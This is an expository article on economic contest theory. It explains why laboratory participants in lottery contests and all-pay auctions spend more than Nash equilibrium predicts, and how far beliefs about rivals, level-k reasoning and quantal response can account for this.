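# Out-of-equilibrium beliefs in contests: how expectations about a rival's effort bear on behaviour that equilibrium does not predict

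## Contests, equilibrium and the excess effort seen in experiments

In economics, a contest is a competition in which every player spends money or other resources trying to win, and nobody gets them back. Firms that lobby for the same broadcasting licence all pay their lobbyists, though only one firm gets the licence. Patent races and lawsuits are also contests, because the losers still have to cover their research costs or legal bills. Economists call whatever the players spend "effort", even when it is money.

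Economists study contests partly because they can waste money. Lobbying does not create the licence, so the firms would be better off drawing lots and keeping their money. In a charity raffle, by contrast, the spending benefits the organiser. Outsiders can usually see who won a real contest but not how much effort each side made, so economists also run laboratory contests, in which volunteers compete for small cash prizes and a computer records every choice. These volunteers usually spend a good deal more than game theory predicts, and people in identical positions spend very different amounts. One possible reason is that they expect their rivals to depart from the predicted behaviour. How much this can explain depends on how the prediction is derived.

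### The lottery contest and the all-pay auction

The simplest model is the lottery contest, which the economist Gordon Tullock proposed in 1980. It works like a raffle: a player's chance of winning equals that player's share of all the effort. Call the prize V, the player's own effort x, and the combined effort of all rivals Y. The chance of winning is x/(x + Y), or an equal chance for everyone if nobody spends anything. A player who cares only about average earnings wants to maximise

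V·x/(x + Y) − x.

Each extra unit of effort costs 1 and raises expected winnings by VY/(x + Y)². That gain shrinks as x grows, so the player should go on spending until it has fallen to exactly 1, which happens when (x + Y)² = VY. Solving for x gives the best response, the most profitable effort given what the player expects of the rivals:

x = √(VY) − Y.

With a prize of 100, the best response to a rival who will spend 36 is to spend 60 − 36 = 24. Against a rival who will spend 64 it is 16, and against one who will spend 100 or more it is to stay out. Against a rival who will spend only 4 it is again 16, because 16 already wins four times out of five. Whatever the rival spends, the best response never exceeds V/4, which is 25 here.

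In a Nash equilibrium every player's effort is a best response to what the others actually do. With two identical players, x = √(Vx) − x, and so x = V/4. With n identical players the rivals' total is (n − 1)x, and the same condition gives (n − 1)V/n² each. The lottery contest has no other equilibrium. For a prize of 100 the numbers are these:

| Players | Effort of each | Total effort | Expected payoff of each |
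|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 50 | 25 |
| 4 | 18.75 | 75 | 6.25 |
| 10 | 9 | 90 | 1 |

Total equilibrium effort rises towards the value of the prize as more players join, but never reaches it. Two players who could trust each other to spend nothing would each expect to earn 50, twice their equilibrium payoff.

In the all-pay auction, by contrast, the highest effort always wins. No pair of fixed efforts can be an equilibrium. If a rival is sure to spend 40, the player should spend 41, whereupon the rival should spend 42, and so on up to about 100, where dropping out becomes the better choice and the cycle can start again. In the two-player equilibrium, each player picks an amount between 0 and 100 at random, with every amount equally likely. Against such a rival, spending x wins the prize of 100 with probability x/100, so every amount earns zero on average and neither player has a reason to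 change. Each player spends 50 on average, so together they spend an average of 100, the whole value of the prize.

The lottery contest and the all-pay auction belong to one family of games, in which the organiser raises each effort to some power before working out the shares. A power of 1 gives the lottery contest. As the power grows, a small lead counts for more, and in the limit the game becomes the all-pay auction. Baye, Kovenock and de Vries (1994) proved in *The solution to the Tullock rent-seeking game when R > 2* that with two players, average total effort never exceeds the prize in equilibrium, whatever the power. Total effort in a single all-pay auction can still exceed the prize, since both players may happen to choose high amounts. So equilibrium predicts widely scattered efforts in an all-pay auction, whereas in a lottery contest it predicts that everyone chooses the same effort.

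### Two ways to leave the equilibrium

In equilibrium, each player holds a correct belief about what the others will spend and best responds to that belief. Behaviour can depart from equilibrium when either condition fails.

Suppose a player in a two-player lottery contest for a prize of 100 spends 16 instead of the equilibrium 25. The player may have expected the rival to spend 64 and chosen the best response. Or the player may have expected the rival to spend 25 and spent less than the best response for fear of losing money. Both explanations fit a choice of 16, so an experimenter who wants to tell them apart has to find out what the player expected.

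An out-of-equilibrium belief is an expectation that a rival will choose something other than the equilibrium effort. Such a belief need not be mistaken, since a belief is mistaken only if it differs from what the rival does. If players usually spend 36 when the equilibrium effort is 25, expecting a rival to spend 36 is correct but out of equilibrium, while the equilibrium belief of 25 is mistaken.

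Misjudging a rival in this way also barely reduces a player's expected payoff. A player who expects the rival to spend 36 spends 24, and one who expects 25 spends 25. If the rival spends 36, their expected payoffs are 16.00 and 15.98. The second player's error of 11 lowers the expected payoff by only 0.02 points, too little to notice when a random draw decides the winner. Larger errors can reduce it much more. A player who expects 100 and stays out when the rival spends 25 gives up an expected 25 points. But players can misjudge their rivals considerably without losing enough to correct their beliefs.

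### What people spend in the laboratory

Millner and Pratt (1989) were the first to test Tullock's model in a laboratory, in *An experimental investigation of efficient rent-seeking* (rent-seeking is the economists' term for spending to capture a privilege). Pairs competed for $8, so the equilibrium effort was $2 each. Average effort over 146 observations was $2.24, which means that pairs together spent 56 per cent of the prize, compared with 50 per cent in equilibrium. Baye and colleagues judged this small gap only marginally significant, and Millner and Pratt left its cause an open question.

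In *Reexamining Efficient Rent-Seeking in Laboratory Markets*, Shogren and Baik (1991) gave participants a table of the expected payoff from each combination of efforts, and found behaviour consistent with equilibrium. One could conclude that people exert excess effort only because they cannot calculate the expected payoffs in their heads.

The next experiment, reported by Potters, de Vries and van Winden (1998) in *An experimental examination of rational rent-seeking*, made that hard to believe. They objected that Shogren and Baik had the same ten pairs play each other repeatedly, which makes it easier for opponents to hold spending down together, so they kept the payoff table but drew new pairs in each of 30 rounds. Every participant received 15 points a round and could spend any of them competing for a prize of 13. Sixty-six people played the lottery contest and fifty played the all-pay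 auction.

| | Lottery contest: equilibrium | Lottery contest: observed | All-pay auction: equilibrium | All-pay auction: observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean effort | 3 | 5.05 | 6 | 5.96 |
| Standard deviation | 0 | 3.30 | 3.74 | 3.78 |
| Contests in which the pair spent more than the prize | 0% | 21% | 39% | 38% |

In the lottery contest the most common choice was 3, the equilibrium effort, but efforts ranged from 1 to 15, and the mean was still 4.50 in the last ten rounds. Participants had a table from which a careful reader could see that raising effort above 3 never increases earnings, whatever the rival does. They earned 25.49 guilders on average, against 27.75 in equilibrium, and this small loss may be part of why the excess effort lasted.

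The all-pay result supports the theory mostly at the level of averages. Equilibrium requires individuals to mix evenly over the range, but the data ruled this out for 43 of the 50. The match also does not carry over to larger groups. Chowdhury, Kovenock and Mukherjee (2024), in *Experimental Research on Contests*, report excess effort in all-pay auctions with more than two players, and that efforts in these auctions bunch at the high and low ends of the range.

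There is much more evidence on the lottery contest. Sheremeta (2013), in *Overbidding and Heterogeneous Behavior in Contest Experiments*, collected 30 experiments with identical players and compared average effort with equilibrium effort in each. Twenty-eight showed statistically significant excess effort. The median excess was 72 per cent, and the excess ranged from 10 to 256 per cent among those 28 experiments. In several experiments, participants lost money on average.

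Both exceptions had tight limits on spending. Shogren and Baik's participants could spend at most 24 on a prize of 32, and their mean of 8.11 was close to the predicted 8. Schmidt and colleagues (2005) set a limit of 20 for a prize of 72, and their participants spent less than the equilibrium amount. Sheremeta suspected that the limits mattered, since a person who chooses partly at random cannot overshoot by much when the range is short. Across the whole set of experiments, excess effort rose with the size of participants' budgets relative to the prize and with the number of players. From those two patterns, Sheremeta estimated an excess of only about 22 per cent for a two-player contest in which each player's budget equals the prize. The 72 per cent figure therefore depends on the designs that experimenters chose and is not a general measure of how much people overspend.

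Lim, Matros and Turocy ran a contest experiment with a prize of 1,000 and groups of two, four or nine players. Equilibrium effort per player falls from 250 to 187.5 to about 99 as the group grows, but actual effort was 325, 302 and 326, so people seem hardly to have adjusted to group size. The two-player groups spent 650 in total, which is more than the equilibrium amount but less than the value of the prize. The four-player groups spent about 1,200, and the nine-player groups spent nearly three times the value of the prize. Economists call total spending above the value of the prize over-dissipation, and a contest can show a lot of excess effort without it.

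The second regularity is that effort varies widely, both between people and from round to round. In a lottery contest with four players and a prize of 80, each participant spends 15 in equilibrium. In the data that Sheremeta plotted for such a contest, some people averaged far more than others, and the same person's effort changed sharply between rounds. In another experiment, reported in *Experimental Research on Contests* (Sheremeta, 2018), almost 80 per cent of participants spent more than predicted. Effort usually falls as people gain experience, but it usually stays well above equilibrium. People who have just won also tend to spend more in the next round, though the draws are independent.

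Later work has not overturned either regularity. Chowdhury and colleagues list them as the field's two regular findings and call them overbidding and overspreading. *Overbidding and heterogeneous behavior in contest experiments* (Chowdhury and Marini, 2024), the closest thing to a newer meta-analysis, re-examines Sheremeta's 30 studies and again finds that excess effort rises with the number of players. It also finds more excess effort in contests that people play only once, but this result is less secure because it rests on seven data points, all from the United States and five from a single study. Chowdhury and Marini concede that they could not weight the studies by size or precision, as a proper meta-analysis would, and the experiments come from only five Western countries.

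Recent experiments still find excess effort. Sylwestrzak (2025) found that groups spent more than predicted in all four versions of a contest, though spending fell over the rounds. Duffy, Holdahl and colleagues (2026), in *Selection Pressure in Repeated Contests*, treated excess competition as established and reduced it by replacing participants who performed badly.

### Where the excess could come from

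Possible explanations for the excess effort concern either players' choices or their beliefs. Players may want more than the prize money, because they enjoy winning or like to see a rival lose. They may also choose imprecisely. Potters and colleagues favoured this explanation, since random errors around an equilibrium of 3 on a scale from 0 to 15 have far more room above than below. Among the explanations based on beliefs, players may misjudge the prize or their own ability. *Overconfidence in Tullock Contests* (Santos-Pinto and Sekeris, 2025) showed that players who overrate the impact of their own effort can spend more or less than equilibrium, depending on how overconfident they are and how many players compete. Players may also judge the prize and their ability correctly, but expect rivals to spend something other than the equilibrium effort and best respond to that expectation.

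## The most that beliefs about a rival's effort can explain

A player who expects a rival to depart from equilibrium, and best responds to that expectation, will often depart from equilibrium too. But in a lottery contest, such a player will never spend more than a quarter of the prize. With two equal players, equilibrium effort is also a quarter of the prize, so beliefs about the rival cannot explain any effort above equilibrium. They can explain some of it when there are more players or unequal prizes, and possibly all of it in an all-pay auction.

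### The ceiling in a lottery contest

The best-response formula came from comparing the cost of one more unit of effort, which is 1, with the expected winnings it adds, VY/(x + Y)². This gain depends on Y, the rivals' total, which the player can only guess, so it helps to ask how large it could possibly be. If Y is tiny, the player is almost sure to win already and more effort adds little. If Y is huge, one more unit hardly changes the odds. The gain is greatest when the contest is even, at Y = x. To prove this, start from the fact that (x + Y)² − 4xY equals (x − Y)², which is never negative. So (x + Y)² is at least 4xY, and therefore

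VY/(x + Y)² ≤ VY/(4xY) = V/(4x).

Once x passes V/4, the right-hand side is less than 1, so another unit of effort costs more than it can bring in, and the player's payoff falls as x rises, whatever the rivals do. This also holds if the rivals spend nothing, because the player then wins for certain and extra effort brings in nothing.

Here is the comparison between spending 25 and spending 40 on a prize of 100:

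| Rivals' total effort | Expected payoff from 25 | Expected payoff from 40 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75.0 | 60.0 |
| 25 | 25.0 | 21.5 |
| 40 | 13.5 | 10.0 |
| 100 | −5.0 | −11.4 |

Spending 25 earns more than spending 40 in every row, and would do so whatever the rival spent, so 25 strictly dominates 40. Bruner, Cox and colleagues (2019), in *Strategic Thinking in Contests*, state the general result that, with two players, equilibrium effort is the maximum of the best-response function and strictly dominates any higher effort. The loss from spending more than this can be very small. If the rival spends 27, a player who spends 30 instead of 25 loses only about 0.45 points on average.

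Most people expect a range of efforts from a rival. A player may think that 10 is likely, 40 less likely and 90 unlikely but possible. The ceiling of V/4 still holds, because raising effort beyond it lowers the payoff against each of those numbers and so lowers the expected payoff. The number of rivals does not matter either, since only their total effort enters the formula. In a lottery contest, the ceiling is also the same for a player who overrates the impact of their own effort by a constant factor, the kind of overconfidence that Santos-Pinto and Sekeris study. A player who overestimates the prize can exceed V/4, because their ceiling is a quarter of what they think the prize is worth.

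Below the ceiling, uncertainty about a rival's effort can raise or lower a player's own effort. A player who is sure that the rival will spend 34 should spend about 24, but one who thinks 4 and 64 equally likely should spend only 16, even though the average is also 34. The effect reverses when expectations are high. A player who is sure that the rivals will spend 100 in total should stay out, but one who thinks totals of 25 and 175 equally likely should spend about 16, because there is an even chance that the contest is worth entering.

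### Two equal players

With two equal players, the equilibrium effort is V/4, which is also the highest effort that any belief about the rival can justify. Any mistake about the rival's effort therefore lowers a player's own. For a prize of 100, the best response is 16 instead of 25 whether a player expects the rival's effort to be 4 or 64. This makes it hard to infer beliefs from choices. Every effort between 0 and 25 is the best response to two different expectations, one below 25 and one above, and only an effort of exactly 25 fits a single expectation.

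Average effort in the laboratory is above the ceiling. It was $2.24 against a ceiling of $2 in Millner and Pratt's experiment, and 5.05 against 3.25 in the lottery contest of Potters and colleagues. The best response to a rival who spends 5.05 is about 3.05, slightly less than the equilibrium 3.25, so the excess can't be explained by players having learned to expect overspending from each other. Beliefs could explain the low efforts in such data, and so part of the scatter, but not the high ones.

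### More players, or unequal prizes

The ceiling stays at V/4 as the group grows, while equilibrium effort, (n − 1)V/n², falls. A gap opens between them, and beliefs can fill it. For a prize of 100:

| Players | Equilibrium effort | Ceiling | Largest excess that beliefs allow | Total if everyone is at the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 25 | 0% | 50 |
| 3 | 22.2 | 25 | 12.5% | 75 |
| 4 | 18.75 | 25 | 33% | 100 |
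| 5 | 16 | 25 | 56% | 125 |
| 10 | 9 | 25 | 178% | 250 |

In the five-player equilibrium, each player spends 16 and faces a total of 64 from the other four. If each player instead expects the other four to spend only 25 between them, the best response is to spend 25. The five then spend 125 in total, which is more than the prize of 100, even though each has best responded to a belief. Each has a one-in-five chance of winning and so an expected loss of 5, compared with an expected gain of 4 in equilibrium. The mistaken beliefs account for the whole difference between this total and the equilibrium total of 80. With four players or fewer, beliefs cannot push the total above the prize.

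Beliefs can explain excess effort, however, only if players underestimate one another. In groups of three or more, equilibrium already places each player on the falling side of the best-response curve, where expecting rivals to spend more calls for spending less. Players who correctly foresee that everyone else will overspend should therefore cut back. In the example, each of the five players expected the others to spend 25 in total, but they spent 100, and the best response to 100 is to spend nothing.

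This makes the results of the group-size experiment by Lim, Matros and Turocy hard to explain by beliefs alone. With their prize of 1,000, the ceiling was 250, but average effort exceeded 300 at every group size. In the nine-player groups, average effort was about 227 above equilibrium. Beliefs could explain at most 151 of that, and only if every player had expected their eight rivals to spend about 250 in total, when they actually spent about 2,600. A player who cared only about money and correctly predicted the rivals' total would have spent nothing in the nine-player groups and about 46 in the four-player groups.

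Unequal prizes open a similar gap even with two players. Suppose that winning is worth 100 to the stronger player and 50 to the weaker. Each should add effort until one more unit raises expected winnings by exactly 1. For the stronger player this means 100 × (weaker's effort) = (total effort)², and for the weaker 50 × (stronger's effort) = (total effort)². The equilibrium efforts are therefore 22.2 for the stronger player and 11.1 for the weaker. The most effort that any belief about the rival can justify is 25 and 12.5 respectively. A stronger player who expects the weaker one to put in 25 will also put in 25, which is 12.5 per cent above equilibrium.

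But the stronger player has little reason to expect that of the weaker player, who wastes money by spending more than 12.5. A stronger player who knows the other's prize and expects the other not to waste money will expect at most 12.5 and spend no more than 22.9. The gap between equilibrium effort and the most effort that any belief can justify grows with the inequality between the prizes. When the prizes are 100 and 20, the gap is 80 per cent of equilibrium effort for both players.

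When prizes are very unequal, players may also never correct their wrong beliefs. In *Best-Response Dynamics in Lottery Contests*, Ghosh and Goldberg (2023) studied players who take turns, each best responding to the rival's last move. Two equal players get close to equilibrium within a few moves. If the first expects an effort of 4, it spends 16, the rival answers with 24, and the first then spends 24.99. When one prize is ten times the other, the players can instead cycle. In their example, rescaled to prizes of 100 and 10, the weaker player spends 0.03 and the stronger answers with 1.7. The weaker then raises its effort to 2.4 and the stronger to 13.2, which is more than the weaker player's whole prize. The weaker player drops out, the stronger cuts its effort to almost nothing, and the weaker comes back in with 0.03. The stronger player's effort of 13.2 is well above its equilibrium effort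 of 8.3, and it recurs as long as both players expect the last move to be repeated. In their simulations, the cycling stopped once the larger prize was less than 6.25 times the smaller.

### Contests that reward a lead more strongly

The ceiling extends to Tullock's general model, in which each player's chance of winning is proportional to effort raised to a power r. For a player who exerts effort x and wins with probability p, one more unit of effort adds rVp(1 − p)/x to expected winnings. Since p(1 − p) is largest at even odds, where it is 1/4, this gain is at most rV/(4x). A player who maximises expected money therefore never gains from raising effort above rV/4.

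Two equal players each spend rV/4 in equilibrium, provided r is at most 2. This equals the ceiling, so here too, wrong beliefs about the rival can only lower effort. With a prize of 100, the ceiling and the equilibrium are both 37.5 at r = 1.5 and both 50 at r = 2. At r = 2 the players together spend the whole prize and earn nothing on average.

When r exceeds 2, this equilibrium breaks down because each player would spend more than half the prize for half a chance of winning it, and would do better to spend nothing. *The Complexity of Tullock Contests* (2024) gives a proof for any number of players. A player's effort is worth making only if, after all efforts are raised to the power r, it makes up at least (r − 1)/r of the total. When r exceeds 2, that share is more than half, so two players cannot both reach it. Nor can one player be active alone, since that player would cut effort towards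 zero and the others would come in. Equilibrium therefore requires players to randomise.

Beliefs can also explain higher effort as r rises past 2. The largest effort that can be a best response to a definite expectation is then V(r − 1)/r. For a prize of 100, this is 75 at r = 4 and approaches 100 as r grows and the contest turns into an all-pay auction.

### All-pay auctions

In an all-pay auction for a prize of 100, a player who expects the rival to spend 60 should spend a little more than 60, expecting to win for certain and keep almost 40. If both players expect the other to spend 60, they spend about 120 in total and each loses about 10 on average. The same wrong guess by both players is enough to explain these losses, without assuming that they enjoy winning or make arithmetic mistakes.

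Any effort up to V can be a best response to some belief. Even a player with a correct equilibrium belief has no monetary reason to prefer 10 to 90, because every effort from 0 to V earns zero on average against the equilibrium rival. Only efforts above V are sure to lose money. In the all-pay auction that Potters and colleagues ran, with a prize of 13 and at most 15 to spend, only efforts of 14 and 15 fall in that range.

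The excess effort that beliefs can explain grows quickly with the number of players. *Dissipation of contestable rents by small numbers of contenders* (Hillman and Samet, 1987) derives an equilibrium in which each of n players randomises, spending no more than x with probability (x/V) to the power 1/(n − 1), where V is the value of the prize. As n rises, small efforts become more likely and average effort, V/n, falls. In equilibrium, five players competing for 100 spend 20 each on average, but a player who expects the highest rival to spend 95 can sensibly spend 96. In theory, beliefs alone could therefore explain the excess effort that experimenters find in larger all-pay auctions. Other sources could also explain it, and data on effort alone cannot show which is responsible.

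### Risk aversion

All these limits assume a player who cares only about average earnings. For risk-averse players, who dislike a loss more than they like an equal gain, more effort makes losing less likely but also makes a loss larger. Bruner and colleagues describe the theoretical effect of risk aversion as ambiguous in general, although in experiments the more risk-averse participants tend to spend less.

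*Risk-Aversion and Prudence in Rent-Seeking Games* (Treich, 2009) shows that, between two equal players, risk aversion lowers equilibrium effort if and only if the players are also prudent. Prudence means that the value of extra money rises at an increasing rate as a person gets poorer. In an even contest, a player pays for the last unit of effort as a richer winner half the time and as a poorer loser half the time. For a risk-averse and prudent player, paying after a loss reduces utility so much that the last unit of effort before V/4 takes away more utility than the better odds add, so the player spends less than V/4.

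Out of equilibrium, some attitudes to risk can raise effort slightly above V/4, because a risk-averse player who expects a weak rival may spend more than a risk-neutral one for safety. The excess seems small. In *Behavioral Variation in Tullock Contests*, Masiliunas, Mengel and Reiss (2014) calculated best responses for a moderately risk-averse, a risk-neutral and a moderately risk-seeking player in a two-player contest for 16, and none of the three ever gained by spending more than 4, which is V/4. In the all-pay auction, Hillman and Samet found that risk aversion lowers average total effort below the value of the prize.

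### What a player must think of the rival

So far, players could hold any expectation about a rival's effort, however odd. If a player expects a rival to spend 64 on a prize of 100, the player's best response is to spend 16, but no sensible rival who wants money would spend 64. The next question is which efforts can still be best responses if players must also expect their rivals to be sensible.

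The standard answer is rationalizability, which Bernheim and Pearce introduced separately in 1984. *A Primer on Strategic Games* (2011) describes it as a process of elimination. The first step removes every effort that is not a best response to any belief. The next removes every effort that was a best response only to beliefs involving the efforts just removed, and so on until nothing more can be removed. The remaining efforts are rationalizable. By a theorem in lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, the rationalizable choices are exactly those consistent with common knowledge of rationality, meaning that all players are rational, all know it, all know that all know it, and so on. According to the notes, however, the process often stops too early to predict much.

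The all-pay auction is a case of that. Every effort from 0 to V is a best response to a rival who randomises evenly over the same range, so elimination removes only the efforts above V. (This depends on allowing uncertain beliefs. If each player had to be certain of the rival's exact effort, and effort could take any value, the process would leave nothing at all, because there is no smallest amount by which to outbid someone.)

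In the five-player lottery contest for 100, the wasteful outcome survives too. Spending 25 is a best response if one rival spends 25 and the other three spend nothing. Spending nothing is a best response if all four rivals spend 25. Each effort is a best response to some combination of the two, so elimination can remove neither. All five players could therefore spend 25, a total of 125 for a prize of 100, without being confused or thinking anyone else is. Each would only have to expect, wrongly, that three of the others would spend nothing.

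Two equal players have much less freedom. Masiliunas and colleagues used a contest for a prize of 16 in which efforts had to be whole numbers from 1 to 16. The ceiling removes everything above 4 at once. If both players understand this, the expected payoffs that still matter are these:

| Own effort | Rival spends 1 | Rival spends 2 | Rival spends 3 | Rival spends 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.00 | 4.33 | 3.00 | 2.20 |
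| 2 | 8.67 | 6.00 | 4.40 | 3.33 |
| 3 | 9.00 | 6.60 | 5.00 | 3.86 |
| 4 | 8.80 | 6.67 | 5.14 | 4.00 |

An effort of 3 now earns more than 1 or 2 in every column, so 1 and 2 are eliminated. Against a rival limited to 3 and 4, an effort of 4 earns more than 3, which leaves only the equilibrium, where both players choose 4. In a contest for 100 in whole points, the ceiling removes every effort above 25, and the lowest surviving effort then rises from 0 to 1, 9, 21 and finally 25. With three players, elimination also leaves a single effort, 22 each.

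If effort can take any value, however, every positive amount up to V/4 survives elimination. Spending 16 is a best response to 4, which is a best response to about 0.17, which is a best response to about 0.0003, which is a best response to about a billionth. Ghosh and Goldberg run best responses backwards in the same way and get a sequence that shrinks towards zero without reaching it. Since there is always a smaller positive effort to serve as the next belief, elimination removes none of these amounts.

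If money has a smallest unit, the chain has to stop. In a contest for 100 with whole-number efforts, spending 1 makes sense only for a player who thinks the rival may well spend nothing, or far more than 25. Spending nothing makes no sense against a rival who stays within the ceiling. This rules out 1, then the efforts that made sense only if the rival might spend 1, and so on upwards. Allowing cents adds only two steps, with the lowest surviving effort rising from 0.01 to 0.99, 8.96, 20.97, 24.82 and then 25. Nobody in a laboratory can spend a billionth of a point, so it seems unwise to rest much on the never-ending chain. The chain could not explain excess effort in any case, since every effort it justifies is at or below V/4.

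In a real two-player lottery contest, where the smallest coin limits how finely effort can vary, a player who expects anything but the equilibrium effort must doubt something about the rival. Someone who expects 64 must think that the rival is confused or wants something besides the prize money. Someone who expects 4 must have a less direct reason, such as thinking that the rival expects the player not to bother competing. These opinions are not unreasonable. About 60 per cent of the choices in Masiliunas and colleagues' standard contest were above the ceiling, so a participant who expected a rival to exceed it would usually have been right. But the best response to such a rival in that contest is still no more than 4.

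## The view that players misjudge how rivals reason, or choose imprecisely

Few participants in an experiment are likely to reason about what a rival thinks they think, and so on, until they reach the equilibrium. Economists have relaxed equilibrium in two main ways to allow for this. In level-k and cognitive hierarchy models, players best respond to wrong beliefs, because they assume their rivals have reasoned through fewer steps. In quantal response equilibrium, players have correct beliefs about how their rivals behave but choose imprecisely. Of the two, only imprecise choice can push effort in a lottery contest above V/4, a quarter of the prize's value, because no belief about rivals justifies more than that.

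### Reasoning a few steps ahead

The level-k model starts from an imaginary level-0 player, who does not think about the game and picks each effort within their budget with equal probability. A level-1 player best responds to the belief that every rival is at level 0, a level-2 player to the belief that every rival is at level 1, and so on. Bernard (2010) introduced the model to contest theory in *Level-k reasoning in contests*.

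Take a lottery contest between two players with a prize of 100 and budgets of 100. A level-1 player expects a rival who spends at random, so the chance of winning with an effort of x, averaged over everything the rival might spend, is (x/100) × ln(1 + 100/x), where ln is the natural logarithm. The expected payoff, x × ln(1 + 100/x) − x, peaks at an effort of about 19. A level-2 player expects 19 and spends 24.6. A level-3 player expects 24.6 and spends almost exactly 25, the equilibrium effort. Effort therefore rises towards equilibrium from level 1 to level 3, and only the level-0 player, who has no beliefs and spends 50 on average, overspends.

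Larger groups behave differently. These are the efforts for a prize of 1,000 and a budget of 1,200, in whole tokens:

| Level | 2 players | 4 players | 9 players |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (average) | 600 | 600 | 600 |
| 1 | 172 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 243 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 250 | 52 | 81 |
| 4 | 250 | 239 | 157 |
| 5 | 250 | 130 | 0 |
| Equilibrium | 250 | 187.5 | 98.8 |

A level-1 player in a group of four expects three rivals who choose at random to spend 1,800 tokens between them on average, and so stays out. A level-2 player expects everyone else to stay out and spends one token, which is enough to win for certain. A level-3 player expects the three rivals to spend one token each and spends 52. In groups of four and nine, a level-4 player exceeds the equilibrium effort because that player expects too little effort from the others. But experiments on other games suggest that most people reason between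 one and three steps, and at those levels the model never predicts more than equilibrium effort in these contests.

This result depends on how much a rival who chooses at random can spend. If three players compete for a prize of 100, and a level-1 player thinks each rival will pick at random between 0 and 25, the best response is about 24, slightly above the equilibrium effort of 22.2. Level-k reasoning can therefore produce excess effort in a lottery contest, but only if random rivals are assumed to spend modestly.

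The cognitive hierarchy model, which Camerer, Ho and Chong proposed in 2004, makes beliefs less extreme. A player who reasons two steps thinks that some rivals choose at random and others reason one step, in their true relative proportions. The player's only mistake is to ignore rivals who reason two or more steps. The model usually assumes that the number of steps follows a Poisson distribution, so the average number of steps determines the share of each type. If the average is 2, a two-step player thinks that a third of rivals choose at random and two thirds reason one step. In the two-player contest for 100, that player spends about 23, compared with 24.6 if they thought every rival reasoned one step.

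### Correct beliefs and imprecise choices

McKelvey and Palfrey proposed quantal response equilibrium in 1995. In its usual version, a player chooses each effort with probability proportional to e raised to the power λu, where u is the expected payoff from that effort and λ (lambda) measures precision. If λ is 0, players ignore payoffs and choose at random. As λ grows, they almost always choose the best response. It is an equilibrium because players calculate expected payoffs from the rival's true choice frequencies, which follow the same rule.

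A small example shows what this does to effort. Let two players compete for 100 and choose among 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100, and let λ be 0.05 per point, so that an effort that pays 20 points less is 37 per cent as likely. The frequencies that reproduce themselves are these:

| Effort | Expected payoff | How often each player chooses it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.2 | 18% |
| 25 | 26.5 | 44% |
| 50 | 14.8 | 24% |
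| 75 | −2.8 | 10% |
| 100 | −23.0 | 4% |

The best choice is still 25, and it is the most common one, but average effort is 34. One reason, which Potters and colleagues also gave for their own results, is that players have more room to err above the equilibrium than below it. Another is that players can lose less by spending too much than by spending too little. Against a rival who spends 25, a player who spends 50 loses 8.3 points compared with the best response, while a player who spends nothing loses 25.

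Larger budgets leave more room for such mistakes, which fits Sheremeta's finding that excess effort rises with budgets.

### Groups of two, four and nine

*Bounded rationality and group size in Tullock contests* (Lim, Matros and Turocy, 2013) uses the group-size experiment described earlier to test both relaxations. The 156 participants played ten rounds, in new groups each time, and saw their rivals' total spending after each round. The experimenters paid them for one round, at a dollar per 100 tokens.

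Lim and colleagues then fitted a cognitive hierarchy in which everyone above step 0 also chooses imprecisely. When players reason many steps, this model becomes quantal response equilibrium, so comparing the two shows how much the fit improves when beliefs can be wrong. In the table, a fit of 0 means the model predicts no better than random choice, and a fit of 1 means it reproduces the observed frequencies exactly.

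| Group size | Precision λ, correct beliefs | Precision λ, hierarchy | Average steps, hierarchy | Fit, correct beliefs | Fit, hierarchy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.78 | 2.52 | 0.914 | 0.932 |
| 4 | 0.57 | 0.77 | 2.18 | 0.907 | 0.938 |
| 9 | 0.32 | 0.43 | 1.52 | 0.875 | 0.897 |

Allowing for wrong beliefs improves the fit at every group size by more than chance would explain, but only by 0.02 or 0.03. Lim and colleagues also calculated how much a player would gain from using the fitted hierarchy instead of the simpler model. A player who best responded to the hierarchy would spend 213 tokens in a group of two, 129 in a group of four and nothing in a group of nine, compared with 212, 108 and nothing under the simpler model. Expected earnings differ by at most nine cents. Even the small gain in fit may not come from beliefs, since the hierarchy also adds some players who choose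 entirely at random. These players make up about 22 per cent of the nine-player groups, where the fitted average is 1.52 steps of reasoning.

Beliefs alone also cannot explain how much the nine-player groups spent. Their total spending averaged $29.35 for a prize of $10, but even the most favourable beliefs can account for only $22.50, or 2.25 times the prize. To spend even that much, participants would have had to keep believing something that what they saw on the screen contradicted after every round.

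Precision fell as groups grew, meaning that payoffs guided choices less. The λ values are per dollar, so in the simpler model a participant in a group of two was 53 per cent as likely to choose an effort as one that paid a dollar more, compared with 73 per cent in a group of nine. Differences in how much money errors lost do not explain the fall in precision, because the model already accounts for them.

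Participants' changes in effort from round to round fit this. They repeated their last effort about 40 per cent of the time. When they did change it, they moved towards the best response to the previous round 65 per cent of the time in groups of two, 58 per cent in groups of four and 49 per cent in groups of nine. In the largest groups, a change was about as likely to move effort away from the best response as towards it. Lim and colleagues conclude that large groups show excess effort both because imprecise choice would keep individual effort high even if precision stayed the same, and because precision falls as groups grow.

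### Why errors can last

Errors might last because they reduce earnings only slightly. Masiliūnas (2023), in *Learning in Rent-Seeking Contests with Payoff Risk and Foregone Payoff Information*, notes that a player who spends twice the equilibrium amount loses only 7 per cent of the expected payoff. With two players, a prize of 100 and a budget of 100, each player spends 25 in equilibrium and finishes a round with 125 on average. A player who spends 50 against a rival who spends 25 finishes with 116.7 on average.

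The percentage is so small partly because the budget, which the player could have kept without competing, is included in the total. The loss of 8.3 points is a third of the expected gain of 25 from taking part.

The loss from overspending is hard to notice because each draw pays either 100 or nothing, so average earnings over a few rounds depend mostly on luck. A player who tried spending both 25 and 50 against a rival who always spent 25 would need about 270 rounds of each before the expected gap in average earnings was twice its standard error. According to Masiliūnas, no contest experiment had run for more than 60 rounds.

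The argument that players overspend because their errors cost them little works better for small groups than for large ones. In the nine-player groups, participants lost an average of about $2.15 a round, which they could have avoided by spending nothing. Losses of that size are not hard to notice, so the low cost of errors cannot be the main reason that spending stayed so high.

Masiliūnas tested whether people overspend because they learn slowly from noisy payoffs. In an ordinary lottery contest, the money a player spends is at risk and the money kept is safe. One version removed the risk by dividing the prize in proportion to effort, as in a share contest. Another made the contest payoff certain and put the money kept into a lottery. A further version made both risky. If people overspend because they enjoy winning, they should spend less than the equilibrium amount when the lottery is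 attached to the money they keep. If risk merely slows learning, play should approach equilibrium slowly in all three versions with a lottery.

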